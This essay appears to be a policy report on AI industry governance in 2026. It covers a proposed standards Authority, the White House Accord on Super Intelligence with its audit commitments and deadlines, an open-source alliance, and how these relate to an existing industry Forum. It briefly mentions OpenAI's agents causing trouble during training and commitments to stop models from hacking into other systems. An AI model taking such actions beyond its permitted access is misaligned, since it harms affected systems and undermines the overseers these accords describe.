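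Hassabis offered open-source developers representation on the board, but the September reports do not mention it. Many of these developers have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July and the Linux Foundation now runs. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that the alliance lists more than 100 companies, including Mistral and Hugging Face, and that hundreds more are waiting for approval. Nvidia's Mark Weatherford mentioned the talk of new laws in Washington and said that his company was "trying to get in front of this conversation". The alliance is therefore a fairly open example of a body formed under threat of regulation. It does not police anyone, but a company that disliked the Authority's standards could point to its membership in the alliance as evidence of good faith.

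The Authority has no obvious way to reach Chinese developers. Hassabis wanted his standards to cover every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral notes that he did not explain how an American body would get Chinese companies to submit their models. A law could keep an unapproved Chinese service out of the American market, but it would do much less to stop people from downloading model weights from abroad.

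### The White House Accord

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, five days after The Information's story. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

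Besides monitoring its own models, each company promised to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that companies must keep their models from hacking into other systems. The article also says the committee must be independent and make sure the company fixes any problems.

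These promises go beyond anything the Forum has published for its members. They cover training, the stage when OpenAI's agents caused trouble. They also make directors responsible for following up on problems, and most directors have more power over a product launch than the policy staff on the Forum's board.

The weakest part is the outside audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could both report a successful audit after very different checks. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models, though the plan relies on outside auditors.

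The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. These deadlines make the accord more useful than it looked in September because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor, though they do little to help anyone judge whether the auditor is good.

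The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also sue a company for falsely claiming that it had kept its promises, because it can sue over deceptive public statements, as it could with online privacy policies. But Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, which included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. It would be unwise to count on the FTC to sue, even though it was already investigating some of the signatories.

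The Authority might help the accord's signatories find outside auditors, since one of its reported tasks is to certify them. But the companies promised to hire their auditors by the end of December, and the Authority may not open until 2027, so the first auditors will probably start work before anyone has decided what qualifications they need. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If those meetings go well, xAI and Nvidia could help write rules without belonging to the Forum or the Authority.

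### Why not use the Forum?

In the Forum's founding announcement, its four founders promised to build a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Three of them are now planning a separate body to set those standards. They have not publicly explained why, so their reasons have to be inferred from their actions.

The three members may have concluded that the Forum cannot do the job. Its reports prescribe nothing, its budget would not pay for serious testing, and it has no outside directors. They could have changed all of this, since nothing in the Forum's published documents prevents it from hiring testers or appointing outside directors. They would have had to persuade Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but Microsoft's chief executive had praised Hassabis's proposal in July and might have agreed. Starting again also lets them recruit a well-known chief executive and choose a board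 that the public might trust more.

The three companies may instead want the two bodies to do different work. Other industries have separated the bodies that advise and represent companies from those that judge them. American nuclear operators have the Nuclear Energy Institute to represent them in Washington and INPO to inspect them, and brokers have a trade association as well as FINRA. Chemical makers kept both jobs in one association, whose record on enforcement was poor. On this view, the Forum would keep its working groups and its private channel for warnings, while the Authority would turn the results into standards. This separation would also keep frank talk about failed safeguards away from the people judging the models. The companies' public support for the Forum's jailbreak scale in November fits this reading better than the idea that they were preparing to abandon the Forum.

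The dates suggest political pressure mattered too. TechCentral links the industry's sudden unity in July to the shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 about a month earlier, which had shown that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. The Hugging Face break-in, the resignations of worried researchers and the new bills in Congress then added to the pressure. The break-in probably made Hassabis's competitors keener on his idea, but it cannot have prompted the idea, which he had been working on for months before July.

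Pressure alone does not explain why the companies carried on after the White House order stalled, since under the simplest version of the pre-emption theory they would have relaxed once federal oversight looked less likely. They may have expected tougher rules from the states or a later Congress. Or they may want something from one another that no government was offering, such as an assurance that a company that delays a dangerous model won't be the only one to do so. A private benefit of this kind kept INPO going, and it would outlast political attention here too, but only if the Authority could hold its members to the promise.

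The most likely explanation is both political and practical, since the pressure of 2026 made the companies want a body that could judge models and the Forum was not built to do that. The Authority's first standards should show whether the founders still have a use for both bodies. If the Authority adopts the Forum's jailbreak scale and draws on its expert groups, the two bodies will have divided the work. If it instead writes its own scale with the same specialists, the Forum will have trouble justifying its fees to members.
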